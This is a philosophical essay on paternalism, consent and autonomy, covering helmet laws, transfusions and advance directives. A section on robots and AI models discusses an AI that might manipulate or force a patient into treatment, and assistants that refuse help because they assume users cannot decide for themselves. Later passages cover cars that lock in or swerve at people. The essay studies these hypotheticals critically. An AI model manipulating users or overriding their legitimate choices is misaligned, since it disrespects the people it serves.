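B(b) ⇒ X(b)

Ann still plans to pull him back if a car is coming and he is crossing. For her to violate his autonomy, she must believe that his conditions and hers could hold together:

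□P(B(b) ∧ K(b) ∧ X(b))

She can hardly deny this, since she can see that all three are true, and he can't cross while she is holding him. So the autonomy principle seems to forbid her to stop him. The size of the risk makes no difference, so the formula would be the same even if he put his chance of dying at one in two.

Stopping him would be hard paternalism. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* says that restricting self-regarding conduct is morally uncontroversial when the conduct isn't substantially voluntary, and very controversial when it is. The autonomy principle seems to forbid hard paternalism outright, but what it forbids depends a good deal on how people interfere.

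Medical treatment is the clearest case. Suppose a woman refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because her religion forbids it. If her doctor sedates her and gives her the blood anyway, he defeats her plan to keep it out of her body. Under the principle, his act is wrong, and many people who would let Ann hold on to Ben would agree.

A police officer who takes away a man's motorcycle because he isn't wearing a helmet also defeats the man's plan. But if a helmet law is enforced only by fines, the rider can ride bareheaded and pay. He can incur the fine only by riding bareheaded, so riding and being fined are compatible. The law therefore passes the test, unless he also plans to keep his money.

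The result is stranger when a government closes cigarette factories to protect smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "impure" paternalism, because it restricts manufacturers as well as the people it is meant to protect. If a smoker plans to smoke whenever she can buy cigarettes, the government only prevents the condition of her plan from being met, as the spiteful driver did when he kept Ben on the kerb. So if the law wrongs anyone, it wrongs the manufacturers and not the smoker.

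### When an imprudent plan loses protection

All of this assumes that the person's plan is ethical in the theory's sense. Kim and colleagues exclude every plan that fails the utilitarian principle, including imprudent ones, because the principle counts the agent's own welfare too. They probably didn't intend this, since they mention self-defence and stopping people from harming others, but their definition doesn't distinguish harming others from harming oneself.

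The motorcyclist's plan passes the utilitarian principle if

◇∀A′(E(C(b), A′(b)) → u(C(b), A(b)) ≥ u(C(b), A′(b)))

Here C(b) is his reason for riding, A(b) is riding bareheaded, and u is the total expected welfare of an action. A′ is any alternative, and E(C(b), A′(b)) means that A′ is available and passes the other two tests. So he must be able to rationally believe that no such alternative, including riding with a helmet, would do more good.

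Some rough numbers help. Peng, Vaidya and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws to Reduce Injuries*, cite an estimate that wearing a helmet reduces a rider's risk of fatal injury by 42%. Suppose the rider has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying if he rides bareheaded, and has forty good years ahead of him. Wearing a helmet would save him, on average,

0.42 × 0.001 × 40 years ≈ 0.017 years

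or about six good days for each year of riding. If his death would also cost his family the equivalent of ten good years, that adds another day and a half. This leaves out injuries that don't kill him, which would raise the figure.

A man who rides every weekend and loves the wind on his face could sensibly think that riding without a helmet adds more than a week's worth of happiness to his year. He can rationally believe that his plan is best, so the officer must leave his motorcycle alone. Another man doesn't care much about the wind but can't be bothered to fetch his helmet from the garage. He can't rationally believe that fetching it would take away a week's worth of happiness each year, so his plan fails the utilitarian principle and the officer may stop him.

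Ben fares worse than either of them. A one-in-fifty chance of losing forty years shortens his life by more than nine months on average, which is a large loss to accept for the sake of catching a bus. Unless something extraordinary depends on his catching it, his plan is unethical and Ann doesn't violate his autonomy by holding on to him.

She may even have a duty to hold him, because the utilitarian principle also requires her to choose an option that she can rationally believe does the most good. If holding Ben defeats none of his ethical plans and would clearly do more good than letting him go, she acts unethically by respecting his choice, even though the autonomy principle seemed to forbid paternalism.

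There is also a problem about who has to believe what. If the officer must believe not only that the two plans conflict but also that the rider's plan is ethical, she violates his autonomy only if

□ₐ◇ᵦ(the rider's plan is best)

On one reading, stopping him is wrong only if she is compelled to believe that *he* can rationally believe his plan is best. She has no idea how much he enjoys the wind, so she is rarely compelled to believe this, and she may then stop him. On another reading, all that matters is whether his plan actually passes the test, which protects him better. Kim and colleagues don't say which they mean.

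On either reading, the autonomy principle does not ban hard paternalism. It protects people from interference only when they can rationally defend their choices, so nobody has a right to make a foolish choice. One could close this loophole by ignoring a person's own welfare when deciding whether his plan deserves protection. The lazy rider and Ben would then be protected too, provided that their plans didn't do too much harm to anyone else. The theory would then ban hard paternalism, and we could ask whether that ban is too restrictive.

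### The right to choose badly

Mill would accept the ban, because he holds that forcing a competent adult to do something is justified only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He argues partly that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does, and care more about how their lives go. He also thinks that a person's way of living is best partly because it is his own.

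The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin separated these two strands in his essay "Paternalism" (1972). He argued that the first supports only a presumption against interference. A statistician knows more than a rider about the rider's chance of dying, even if the rider may know best how much he enjoys the wind. A defender of Mill can reply that officials who are allowed to interfere when they know best will also interfere when they mistakenly think they do. If they can't reliably tell these cases apart, a flat ban on interference may do more good than judging each case. That argument still depends on results, so evidence that a particular law works well would count against it.

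In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg defends a person's right to make informed choices, whatever their results, by comparing personal sovereignty to national sovereignty. One country may not seize another's finance ministry, even for a week, just because it would manage the budget better. Feinberg thinks personal sovereignty is also all or nothing, so a small intrusion violates it as surely as a large one. This explains why the doctor may not transfuse the woman even if she would be much better off alive. But it also puts a seat-belt law in the same category as forced surgery, which many people find hard to believe.

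Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) argues more specifically that the paternalist goes wrong by not letting a competent person's will *settle* what others do in matters of his own good, even if she gives it a great deal of weight. When a guest says he has had enough to eat, a good host doesn't calculate whether another helping would benefit him. Suppose the officer estimates how much the rider would resent losing his motorcycle, adds this to his pleasure in the wind, concludes that he is slightly better off bareheaded, and lets him go. She has done what he wanted, but she has treated his decision as one more fact about what is good for him.

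If Groll is right, the utilitarian loophole is a mistake even when it gives the right answer. It protects the rider who loves the wind from interference only because his pleasure is large enough, and it never requires the officer to accept that the decision is the rider's. A critic can ask why someone's will should have this authority when he admits that he is choosing badly. Groll can answer that somebody has to decide, and that it is the rider's life. That seems convincing for most choices people make about their lives, but perhaps less so when someone is about to die trying to catch a bus.

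Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think paternalism is objectionable because it is insulting. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin describes it as replacing another person's judgment or agency with one's own, on a matter that is properly that person's, because one thinks one's own is better. Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) also emphasises the negative judgment that paternalists make about a person's ability to run his own life. Quong thinks that acting on this judgment treats an adult as a child and so denies him equal moral status. He regards this as a presumption against paternalism, which other reasons can defeat.

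Paternalism can be insulting even when it doesn't thwart anyone's plans. Suppose Ben asks to borrow Ann's motorcycle. If she refuses because she needs it herself, he has no complaint, but if she refuses because she thinks he can't be trusted to look after himself, he may reasonably feel patronised. Her motive is irrelevant under the autonomy principle, so the principle doesn't distinguish between the two refusals.

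*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) disputes Quong's account, arguing that a state doesn't deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a *justified* negative judgment about his reasoning or willpower. A general law also singles nobody out, whereas a neighbour who confiscated one man's cigarettes would be telling him that he in particular was weak. The article concedes that lawmakers may feel superior to the citizens they restrict, or hold them in contempt.

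Quong's best reply is that a judgment can be true and still be none of the state's business. Even if my neighbour is a much better cook than I am, and I know it, he has no right to come into my kitchen and take over. The objection then depends less on insult than on who has the right to decide, which brings it close to Feinberg's appeal to sovereignty.

### Correcting means and correcting ends

Many defenders of paternalism want to override only some informed choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interfering with the means people choose from interfering with their ends. If a driver prefers safety to convenience but leaves his seat belt off, a seat-belt law makes him do what serves his own preference. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet because he prefers the wind to safety is already acting on his preference, so others can justify making him wear one for his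 own good only by saying that the preference is mistaken or irrational. The encyclopedia calls the first kind of interference weak paternalism and the second strong paternalism, but some writers use those words for soft and hard paternalism. The two distinctions differ because a man can know all the facts, choose freely, and still choose poor means to what he wants.

This table compares the views on whether others may make three riders wear helmets. The last column shows what the autonomy principle implies if the loophole stays open.

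| Why he leaves his helmet off | Soft paternalist | Means paternalist | Ends paternalist | Autonomy principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks helmets are useless in a crash | until he knows the facts | yes | yes | yes |
| He wants to be safe but can't be bothered | no | yes | yes | yes |
| He values the wind more than the added safety | no | no | yes, if his values are mistaken | no, if he can rationally believe the wind is worth it |

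With the loophole open, the autonomy principle permits mostly the same interference as means paternalism, which is odd for a principle of autonomy. It may also permit interference with people's ends. Kim and colleagues say that utility is what an agent is rationally committed to valuing, such as happiness, rather than what people generally value. If the woman who refuses the transfusion believes, and can rationally believe, that accepting blood would deprive her of eternal happiness, her plan passes. But if she simply thinks obeying God matters more than being happy, her plan may fail, and the principle would then permit her doctor to sedate her because she has the wrong end.

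Dworkin's 1972 essay defends limited paternalism on the grounds that rational people would agree to it. They know they are sometimes ignorant, tempted or weak-willed, so he thinks they would let the state restrain them in some of these cases, much as they buy insurance. According to *Mill versus Paternalism*, he concludes roughly that restrictions may be justified when they improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. He would require the authorities to prove how likely and how serious the harm is, and to use a method that doesn't restrict liberty if one exists, even if it costs more.

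The lazy rider might well accept this insurance. The rider who loves the wind would not, and he hasn't agreed to it just because a rational person would have. Dworkin can reply that nobody can write a law that binds only lazy riders, and that protecting them justifies such a small restriction. That may be true, but it is an argument for burdening the rider who loves the wind for the good of others, not for his own good.

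Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She relies on psychological research showing that people discount the future, underestimate familiar risks and expect to be luckier than average. These errors lead us to choose poor means to our own ends, and she doesn't think the freedom to make them is worth the harm they do. She would ban cigarettes, but she opposes making people live by other people's values. She also requires that a restriction work, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient way to get the result.

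Conly answers the charge that paternalism is insulting by arguing that everyone makes these errors. A legislator who votes to ban cigarettes is restraining her own weakness along with everyone else's. This is a good reply to the complaint that paternalists look down on people, but it does less to answer Groll, who objects that the smoker's decision should have settled the matter, no matter how many other people would have decided just as badly.

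One way to try to avoid the dispute is to influence choices without removing any options, which Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call nudging. The encyclopedia's examples include putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, enrolling employees in a pension plan that they may leave, and painting lane markings closer together on a sharp bend so that drivers think they are going faster than they are. All of these satisfy the autonomy principle, because the driver can physically keep his speed and the employee can leave the plan. But the painted lines work by creating an illusion, so satisfying the principle doesn't show that a nudge respects people's judgment. Conly thinks nudges are manipulative and also too weak, since someone who badly wants a cigarette will ignore them.

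Peter de Marneffe offers a reason to treat helmets and transfusions differently. In "Self-Sovereignty and Paternalism" (2013), he accepts that people have a right to control their own minds and bodies, but denies that every restriction for a person's own good violates it. Some liberties matter much more than others for control over one's life. If a doctor is allowed to give a woman a transfusion against her religion, she has lost something central to that control, while a man who has to wear a helmet can still choose his religion, work, friends and motorcycle.

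De Marneffe's position seems to fit most people's judgments better than Feinberg's all-or-nothing view. Feinberg could object that it lets other people rank a person's liberties for him. Some bikers might say that riding without a helmet is a large part of who they are, as others say of their religion. De Marneffe can reply that any theory of rights has to rank liberties by their importance to people generally, but that won't do much to satisfy a biker who values this liberty more than most people do.

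Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) rejects even the presumption against paternalism. Hanna argues that serving a person's interests is always a reason to interfere, and that interfering for this reason isn't wrong in any distinctive way. He also challenges soft paternalists, who would stop a man from crossing a bridge because he doesn't know that it is unsafe, but not because he doesn't know when it was built. To say which kinds of ignorance matter, they seem to need a view about what is good for him, which they hoped to avoid.

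A soft paternalist can answer this by asking what would change the man's own mind. He would turn back if he knew the bridge was about to collapse, but not if he knew its date. This test depends on his own will, though it may be hard to apply to strangers. Hanna has a good reply about transfusions, which is that forcing blood on the woman may not serve her interests, because they include living by her faith and she might feel violated for the rest of her life if she survived. But if the doctor knew that she would soon get over it, Hanna's view would strongly favour forcing her, while Feinberg and Groll would still oppose it.

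### What helmet laws achieve

Whether a law helps people is a question of evidence, and researchers have studied helmet laws unusually well. American states have repeatedly introduced and repealed laws that make all motorcyclists wear helmets. In 1975, 47 states had them, but by 2016 only 19 states and the District of Columbia did. Peng and colleagues reviewed 60 American studies and reported the median change in each outcome:

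| Outcome | After introducing a law for all riders | After repealing one |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet use | +47 percentage points | −39 percentage points |
| Deaths | −32% | +42% |
| Deaths per registered motorcycle | −29% | +24% |
| Injuries | −32% | +41% |
| Injuries per registered motorcycle | −24% | +8% |

All the studies were observational, so other changes could have affected the results. But deaths fell when states introduced the laws and rose when they repealed them, so coincidence is unlikely. The fall in deaths is also about what one would expect from helmets. If half of riders wore them before a law and 97% did afterwards, the 42% estimate implies that deaths would fall by about a quarter. The observed fall was 32%, and some of the difference may be because people rode less.

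That possibility matters morally as well as statistically. A man who sells his motorcycle because he hates helmets can no longer die on it, so his giving up riding looks like a success in the total number of deaths. Dividing deaths by registered motorcycles corrects for this only roughly, and doesn't measure what he lost. Peng and colleagues say that individual rights are beyond the scope of their review.

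Results also vary between countries. Lepard, Spagiari and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in outcomes of mandatory motorcycle helmet legislation by country income level*, combined 25 studies and found that the odds of a motorcyclist dying were 29% lower after a helmet law. The odds of brain injury were 39% lower in rich countries but only 21% lower in poorer ones, where the laws also raised helmet use much less. None of the studies came from Africa or the poorest countries. Even in rich countries, they estimate that a new study might find anything from 47% lower odds of death to 14% higher.

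So the evidence strongly supports the claim that helmet laws protect people who want protection. It doesn't show how many riders are like the man who loves the wind and how many just can't be bothered to wear a helmet. The large rise in helmet use might suggest that many riders care less about the wind than about avoiding a fine. If so, they could hardly think the wind is worth six days of life a year. But some may comply because they can't afford repeated fines.

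The figures also support two arguments for helmet laws that don't depend on the adult rider's own good. One is that universal laws protect young riders. Many states without a universal law still require young riders to wear helmets, yet in three studies, deaths among young riders rose by 116% to 189% after a universal law was repealed. Peng and colleagues point out that police can easily see whether a rider is wearing a helmet, but not how old the rider is. Three studies are not many, but the Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Motorcycle Helmets* draws on 15 sets of results and also finds that universal laws protect young riders much better. Mill allows interference with children for their own good, so he might accept some restriction on adults to protect children.

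The other argument is about cost. CDC's *Motorcycle Injury Prevention* reports that universal helmet use would have saved the United States an estimated $1.5 billion in economic costs in 2017, or $8.9 billion in "comprehensive" costs, which also include a value for lost quality of life. Riders themselves bear much of this loss, so neither figure measures the cost to other people. If the concern is unpaid hospital bills, a state can require insurance and let insured riders choose whether to wear a helmet. Some states do exempt riders who have enough medical cover.

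### Robots and AI models that know better

Designers of care robots face a similar choice. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that follow a law against letting any human come to harm. In *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (Robohub, 2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell argues that this law suits a robot meant mainly to keep an elderly person safe, but not one meant to help her live independently. Falls are an everyday hazard after 65, but she may reasonably prefer the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring. If she wants to go for a steep walk, the robot should let her.

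Sorell thinks everyone should respect a competent adult's decision, neither preventing it nor informing others, as long as it leads only to minor injury. He is stricter in one way than Hooker and Kim, who think reporting a patient's refusal of medicine doesn't violate autonomy. An old woman whose robot tells her daughter about every walk may soon find that she isn't allowed out, so Sorell's rule seems better here. But he protects fewer decisions than Feinberg does, because his rule doesn't cover those that risk serious injury.

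Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who declines treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. An AI system designed to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright would have designers model people as Kantian agents. A system built this way would first respect the patient's refusal and only then help her overcome her fear. A system built to satisfy preferences might also help her with the fear, but Wright argues that it would value her choice only as a way to get her treated. This is close to Groll's objection to the officer who lets the rider go on the basis of the numbers.

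Most AI models can't physically restrain anyone, but they can be designed to withhold help. If a model won't explain how to go without food for ten days, the user can still do it, so the designer passes the autonomy test. Shiffrin would still call the refusal paternalistic if the designer's reason is that users can't be trusted to decide for themselves. Some guidance for AI models supports her view. A clause in *SIGMA* (2026) says a model should make risks clear to a user who may not have considered them and then respect the user's choice. It calls withholding help on the assumption that people can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly asks Claude models to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

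*SIGMA*'s clause covers only matters that are legitimately the user's to decide, but it doesn't settle which matters those are. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who should define flourishing, and when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing. The means paternalist would allow such resistance only when it serves goals the user already has. But a model may have very little information about her goals beyond what she has typed, and its designer could easily mistake an unusual goal for a poor choice of means.

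Cases involving users in distress are harder to classify. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that doing what such a user asks may enable harm, while overriding her expressed intent undermines her autonomy and trust. It criticises existing methods for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy and giving little guidance about responses in between. Someone convinced that only a ten-day fast will make her feel better may already know the medical risks, so repeating them would give her no new information. A soft paternalist would have to decide whether her distress makes the choice less than voluntary.

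## Consent as an exception

Nobody in those cases had asked for the interference. Suppose instead that Ben, who knows he takes stupid risks when he is late, has asked Ann to hold him back if he ever tries to run in front of a car. Most people would think his request makes a large difference to what she may do. The autonomy principle allows for this by making an exception for informed consent.

### How consent changes a plan

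Kim and colleagues' idea that consenting to a risk makes it a condition of one's plan is strange if taken literally, because nobody plays football only *if* somebody might tackle him. Hooker and Kim had put the idea more clearly. Suppose Ben has agreed that others may stop him from doing A whenever some condition G holds. Any rational plan of his to do A then has the form

¬G(b) ∧ D(b) ⇒ A(b)

where D(b) stands for his other conditions. Someone who stops him only when G holds has a plan that includes the condition G(b). Since G(b) and ¬G(b) can't both be true, the two plans can never apply at the same time, so they are consistent. The same kind of contradiction allows Ann to save Ben from a car he hasn't seen, except that here the condition comes from what he has agreed to.

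If consent works like this, the consistency test already gives the right result, and the principle doesn't need a separate exception for consent. The exception matters only when someone has agreed to an interference but his plan lacks the matching condition, perhaps because he has changed his mind. Hooker and Kim describe only the *rational* plans of a person who has consented, which suggests that he has to keep the condition. Whether he has to keep it matters a great deal in the harder cases.

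### The medication case

The case of the patient who refuses his medicine comes from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose scheme of weighted duties Hooker and Kim were criticizing. Taking the drug on time would make him a little more comfortable, and missing it would not harm him. The question is whether the machine that reminds him to take it should tell a supervisor.

The Andersons oppose telling because they accept two medical ethicists' judgement that it would violate the patient's autonomy, and they give this more weight than the small benefit. Hooker and Kim reply that "a preference is not an action plan," so telling does not stop the patient from doing anything he has decided to do.

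Hooker and Kim assume that telling does more good than keeping quiet, and they see no problem with it under the generalization principle. The utilitarian principle requires the best option that passes the other tests, so the designers *must* make the machine tell, though Hooker and Kim don't spell this out. The patient's wish for privacy then counts only to the extent that ignoring it makes him unhappy.

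They give a different answer if the supervisor will take away some of the patient's privileges. He may have planned to use these, so telling could now thwart him. Write

- I(b): the patient has given informed consent to the machine's telling the supervisor.
- M(b): he takes his medicine on time.
- V(b): he wants to use the privileges.
- R(a, b): the machine tells the supervisor that he refused.
- U(b): he uses the privileges.

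Hooker and Kim propose that the machine should tell only if the patient has consented:

I(b) ∧ ¬M(b) ⇒ R(a, b)

A patient who understands this rule has two coherent plans for using his privileges. One applies when he has taken his medicine, and the other when he has neither taken it nor agreed to the reporting:

M(b) ∧ V(b) ⇒ U(b)

¬I(b) ∧ ¬M(b) ∧ V(b) ⇒ U(b)

The machine's rule could interfere with the plan for when he has taken his medicine only if M(b) and ¬M(b) were both true, and with the other plan only if I(b) and ¬I(b) were both true. Neither is possible, so the rule respects his autonomy.

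Now suppose the designers leave consent out and have the machine report every refusal:

¬M(b) ⇒ R(a, b)

A rule that withholds privileges from patients who skip their medicine conflicts with the plan of a patient who hasn't consented, because he can skip his medicine and still want his privileges. Hooker and Kim therefore call the rule unethical if any patient has that plan.

The 2021 version protects the patient less. It condemns the designers only if they must believe that he can't use his privileges once the machine has reported him. If the supervisor might let him off, the designers can rationally believe that he could be reported and still use his privileges, so this version allows the machine to report him without anyone's consent.

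Hooker and Kim don't think a signature is enough for consent. The staff must make sure the patient understands what will happen if he refuses his medicine, perhaps by talking it over with him instead of handing him paperwork. Hooker and Kim's requirement of realistic alternatives also applies here, since without them the staff would be coercing him into giving up his protection against coercion.

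### Wrongs that block no plan

In their answer to the simpler case, Hooker and Kim assume that autonomy concerns only what the patient himself does. But doctors can seriously wrong people without preventing them from doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to perform an experimental procedure on him. The patient isn't doing anything at the time, so the surgeon doesn't block any action of his, and if the procedure has no lasting effects, it needn't defeat any of his later plans either.

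The encyclopedia also compares examining a man's testicles for cancer without his consent to looking carefully at a mole on his cheek from across the desk. The two examinations may have much the same effect on his plans, probably none, but the first is a serious violation and the second may not be a violation at all.

Deception causes similar trouble for the autonomy principle. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, hold that deception directly interferes with a person's ability to decide by her own values. They include deception by omission, as when a surgeon lists infection, bleeding and pain as an operation's risks but omits stroke. The principle can account for this case, because the patient's consent isn't informed and so doesn't exempt the surgeon. But a doctor who tells a dying man that he will recover may leave all of the man's plans unchanged. The same is true of a nurse who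 tells a patient's brother what the patient told her in confidence, or an employer who secretly reads his staff's letters.

Kim and colleagues could use the generalization principle to explain these wrongs. If nurses repeated secrets whenever they felt like it, patients would stop confiding in them. The principle covers many cases, but not a surgeon whose experiment nobody could ever detect, because patients would go on trusting surgeons even if every surgeon did the same. The encyclopedia raises a related objection to basing informed consent on public trust: operating on someone without consent wrongs that person, not only future patients who might lose trust in doctors.

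Another reply is that the patient planned to keep his drinking secret from his brother, and the nurse defeats that plan by telling. But the patient who refused his medicine can also say that he planned to keep this from his supervisor, and then the machine may not report him. If keeping a secret is a plan, Hooker and Kim are wrong about the machine, but if it's only a preference, the autonomy principle doesn't forbid the nurse to tell the brother.

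### Slaves, locked cars and swerving cars

Consent can also make the principle too permissive. McDonald asks about someone who plans to be sold into slavery. Enslavement is normally an extreme violation of the autonomy principle. But if the slave has agreed to it, each of his later plans contains the condition "unless my master forbids it", so his master never interferes with any of them.

The requirement of realistic alternatives helps if he sold himself to feed his children, but not if he was comfortably off and sold himself to raise money for a cause he loved. It also seems too strict for medicine. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the limbs of people who would otherwise have died. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this was plainly permissible, although the patients had no decent alternative.

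DeGrazia and Millum's account of coercion explains the difference better. A robber says "Your money or your life!", and a surgeon may say, in effect, "This operation or your life!" The surgeon isn't coercing anyone, because she isn't responsible for the danger. On their account, a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave someone worse off than he *should* be. A public pharmacist who withholds medicine until the patient pays a bribe is therefore coercing him, even though the patient is no worse off than before. Hooker and Kim could adopt this account, but they would first have to say what people owe one another, which the autonomy principle was supposed to help determine.

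They could also say that slavery causes so much misery that it fails the utilitarian principle. It usually does, but McDonald replies that if an unfair contract produces the most welfare and the victim has agreed to it, the utilitarian principle requires it rather than just permitting it.

Mill would not enforce a slavery contract. In *On Liberty*, he argues that we let people make their own choices for the sake of their freedom, and someone who sells himself gives up all later use of that freedom. He concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a person "should be free not to be free." Feinberg, by contrast, thinks a sovereign person can in principle give up his sovereignty, as a country can, though the state may refuse to enforce the contract because it can't be certain enough that the person's choice was voluntary.

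Hooker and Kim's own account of consent suggests a simpler answer. If consenting means having a condition in one's plans, consent should end when the person drops that condition. A slave who now plans to leave, whatever his master says, no longer consents to being kept. He can always walk out, so he isn't really a slave. But a patient who agreed to lose his privileges if he skipped his medicine can also skip it, drop the condition, and insist on his privileges. The staff would then violate his autonomy by taking them away. Hooker and Kim need consent to be binding to keep their answer to the medication case, but revocable to avoid permitting slavery.

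In McDonald's next case, "Lock", a man buys a self-driving car on terms that keep the doors locked unless he is about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. McDonald argues that all three principles permit this arrangement, yet a man who can't get out of his car has surely lost his autonomy.

However, consent may not be what makes this case permissible. Suppose the driver wants to go home and watch television. If he can't rationally believe that this would do the most good, his plan fails the utilitarian principle and isn't protected, so the car's designers could have locked him in even if he had never agreed to anything. His consent matters only if he can rationally believe that his plan is best while the car's software rates another plan higher. In that case, it seems he should be able to withdraw his consent and get out.

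Letting people withdraw consent is less attractive in McDonald's other case, "Veer". Everyone owns a self-driving car, and everyone has agreed that when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve towards a pedestrian, or towards a group with fewer people than the car is carrying. A pedestrian who saw a car coming would no doubt like to withdraw his consent. But if he may withdraw it, so may everyone else, which would make the agreement useless. He has also had years of safer journeys because other pedestrians were willing to run the same risk.

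McDonald thinks the policy is wrong even though everyone agreed to it, because it treats the pedestrians as mere means to saving the passengers. That is doubtful, since the passengers don't need the pedestrians and would be at least as safe if the road were empty. McDonald modelled the case on the philosopher John Harris's essay "The Survival Lottery" (1975), where the victims are much more clearly means, because doctors kill people chosen by lot and use their organs to save others. Since everyone in McDonald's example is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, the policy could lower everyone's risk of dying, and some people would conclude that it isn't wrong.

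Even someone who accepts the swerving policy needs to explain why people can bind themselves to it but not to slavery. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of any contract that isn't about money or money's worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people can give up some of their rights to informed consent but not others. A patient can ask her doctor to spare her the details until she says otherwise, but perhaps she can't sign away her right to leave a clinical trial. The encyclopedia adds that we need a theory to tell which rights people can give up. The autonomy principle doesn't provide one, because every consent adds the same kind of condition to a plan.

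### Binding one's later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. People now use the term "Ulysses contract" for any arrangement in which someone authorizes others to overrule his later wishes. A person with bipolar disorder may include one in a psychiatric advance directive, asking doctors to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she objects.

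The autonomy principle lets the crew hold Ulysses because it doesn't protect his plan to go to the Sirens. Going would kill him, and he can't rationally believe that this would do the most good. The permission doesn't depend on his order to tie him up, so the crew could also have tied up a passenger who had given no such order.

His order would matter more if his later plan were less obviously disastrous. Suppose a woman has signed a directive and is now sleeping three hours a night and planning to put all her savings into a restaurant. If she can no longer understand or weigh what her doctors tell her, they should usually follow the directive. DeGrazia and Millum hold that a person who writes a directive is exercising a right, unlike someone who only voices an opinion about treatment. But if she is still competent, the usual rule in medicine is that her present refusal overrides any earlier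 consent. Unfortunately, a directive like hers may be most useful early in an episode, when her doctors could prevent the worst of it but she may still be competent.

The autonomy principle compares the plans of different agents, so it has no rule for two conflicting plans of the same person. The doctors defeat her plan for the restaurant if they admit her, and her earlier plan to have them stop her if they don't. Treating her consent as binding always favours the earlier plan, and letting her withdraw it always favours the later one.

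Neither rule seems right in every case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask her, after careful thought and without being ill or confused. Many people would feel that she should keep her promise, but it's much harder to say that this respects her husband's autonomy than that the doctors respect their patient's.

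### People who cannot consent now

People can consent without saying anything. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggests that where forcing one's way into traffic is normal, other drivers may implicitly consent to it. That is plausible when a convention gives silence a meaning. A patient who sees a nurse coming with a syringe and holds out her arm has probably consented too. But an unconscious patient hasn't followed any convention, so doctors who "presume" her consent can sensibly mean only that she *would* have consented.

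Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two objections to giving hypothetical consent any weight. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water under other circumstances. The other is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons behind it. If a patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion because she wants to go on living, her wish to live is already a reason to treat her.

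Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that the patient might have agreed to the transfusion for any number of reasons, such as fear of death, blind trust in doctors, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent explains why it is permissible better than any particular reason does.

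Enoch's answer to the objection about powers depends on why actual consent matters. He imagines five patients who need blood. Two are Christian Scientists committed to refusing it, and two are terrified of needles. In each pair, one patient is conscious and the other is unconscious. The fifth patient is unconscious and would happily have accepted. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the unconscious patient who fears needles, but he finds it more troubling to treat the unconscious Christian Scientist, although both would have refused.

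Enoch argues that the patients differ because the believer's refusal is part of who she is. She wants to have this commitment and wants it to guide what she does. The frightened patient may see his fear as alien to him and want to be rid of it. Enoch borrows this test of a desire's depth from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who looked at whether people want to have the desires they have. Asking what the patients would want if they were fully rational doesn't explain the difference, because perfect rationality might remove the believer's faith as well as the other patient's fear.

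Enoch concludes that consent protects both *nonalienation*, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which means having the final say over certain matters. Sovereignty can be at stake even when nonalienation is not. In Enoch's example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but the decision is his if he insists, because it is his dinner.

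| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? | Enoch's view of giving blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, refuses because of her faith | yes | yes | the most troubling case |
| Conscious, refuses from fear of needles | yes | no | less troubling, and perhaps permissible |
| Unconscious, would refuse because of her faith | no | yes | still troubling |
| Unconscious, would refuse from fear of needles | no | no | permissible |
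| Unconscious, would accept | no | no | permissible |

Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation, because it can show what a person is deeply committed to, but it can't protect sovereignty. If the father has decided to have the salt, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions. For the same reason, Enoch says, claiming that a woman would have agreed to sex if things had been different can't justify sex with her when she has refused.

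DeGrazia and Millum give hypothetical choices a smaller role. They think a guess about what an unconscious patient would choose is useful mainly as evidence of what is good for her, and isn't an exercise of her rights. They would probably agree with Enoch about the fear of needles, since they would let doctors X-ray an unconscious man who had an exaggerated fear of radiation. The believer is a harder case for their view. Enoch points out that survival might be good for her even by her own standards, if her religion forbids accepting blood but doesn't claim that having received it makes her life worse. If so, and if she left no directive, evidence about her interests would favour the transfusion.

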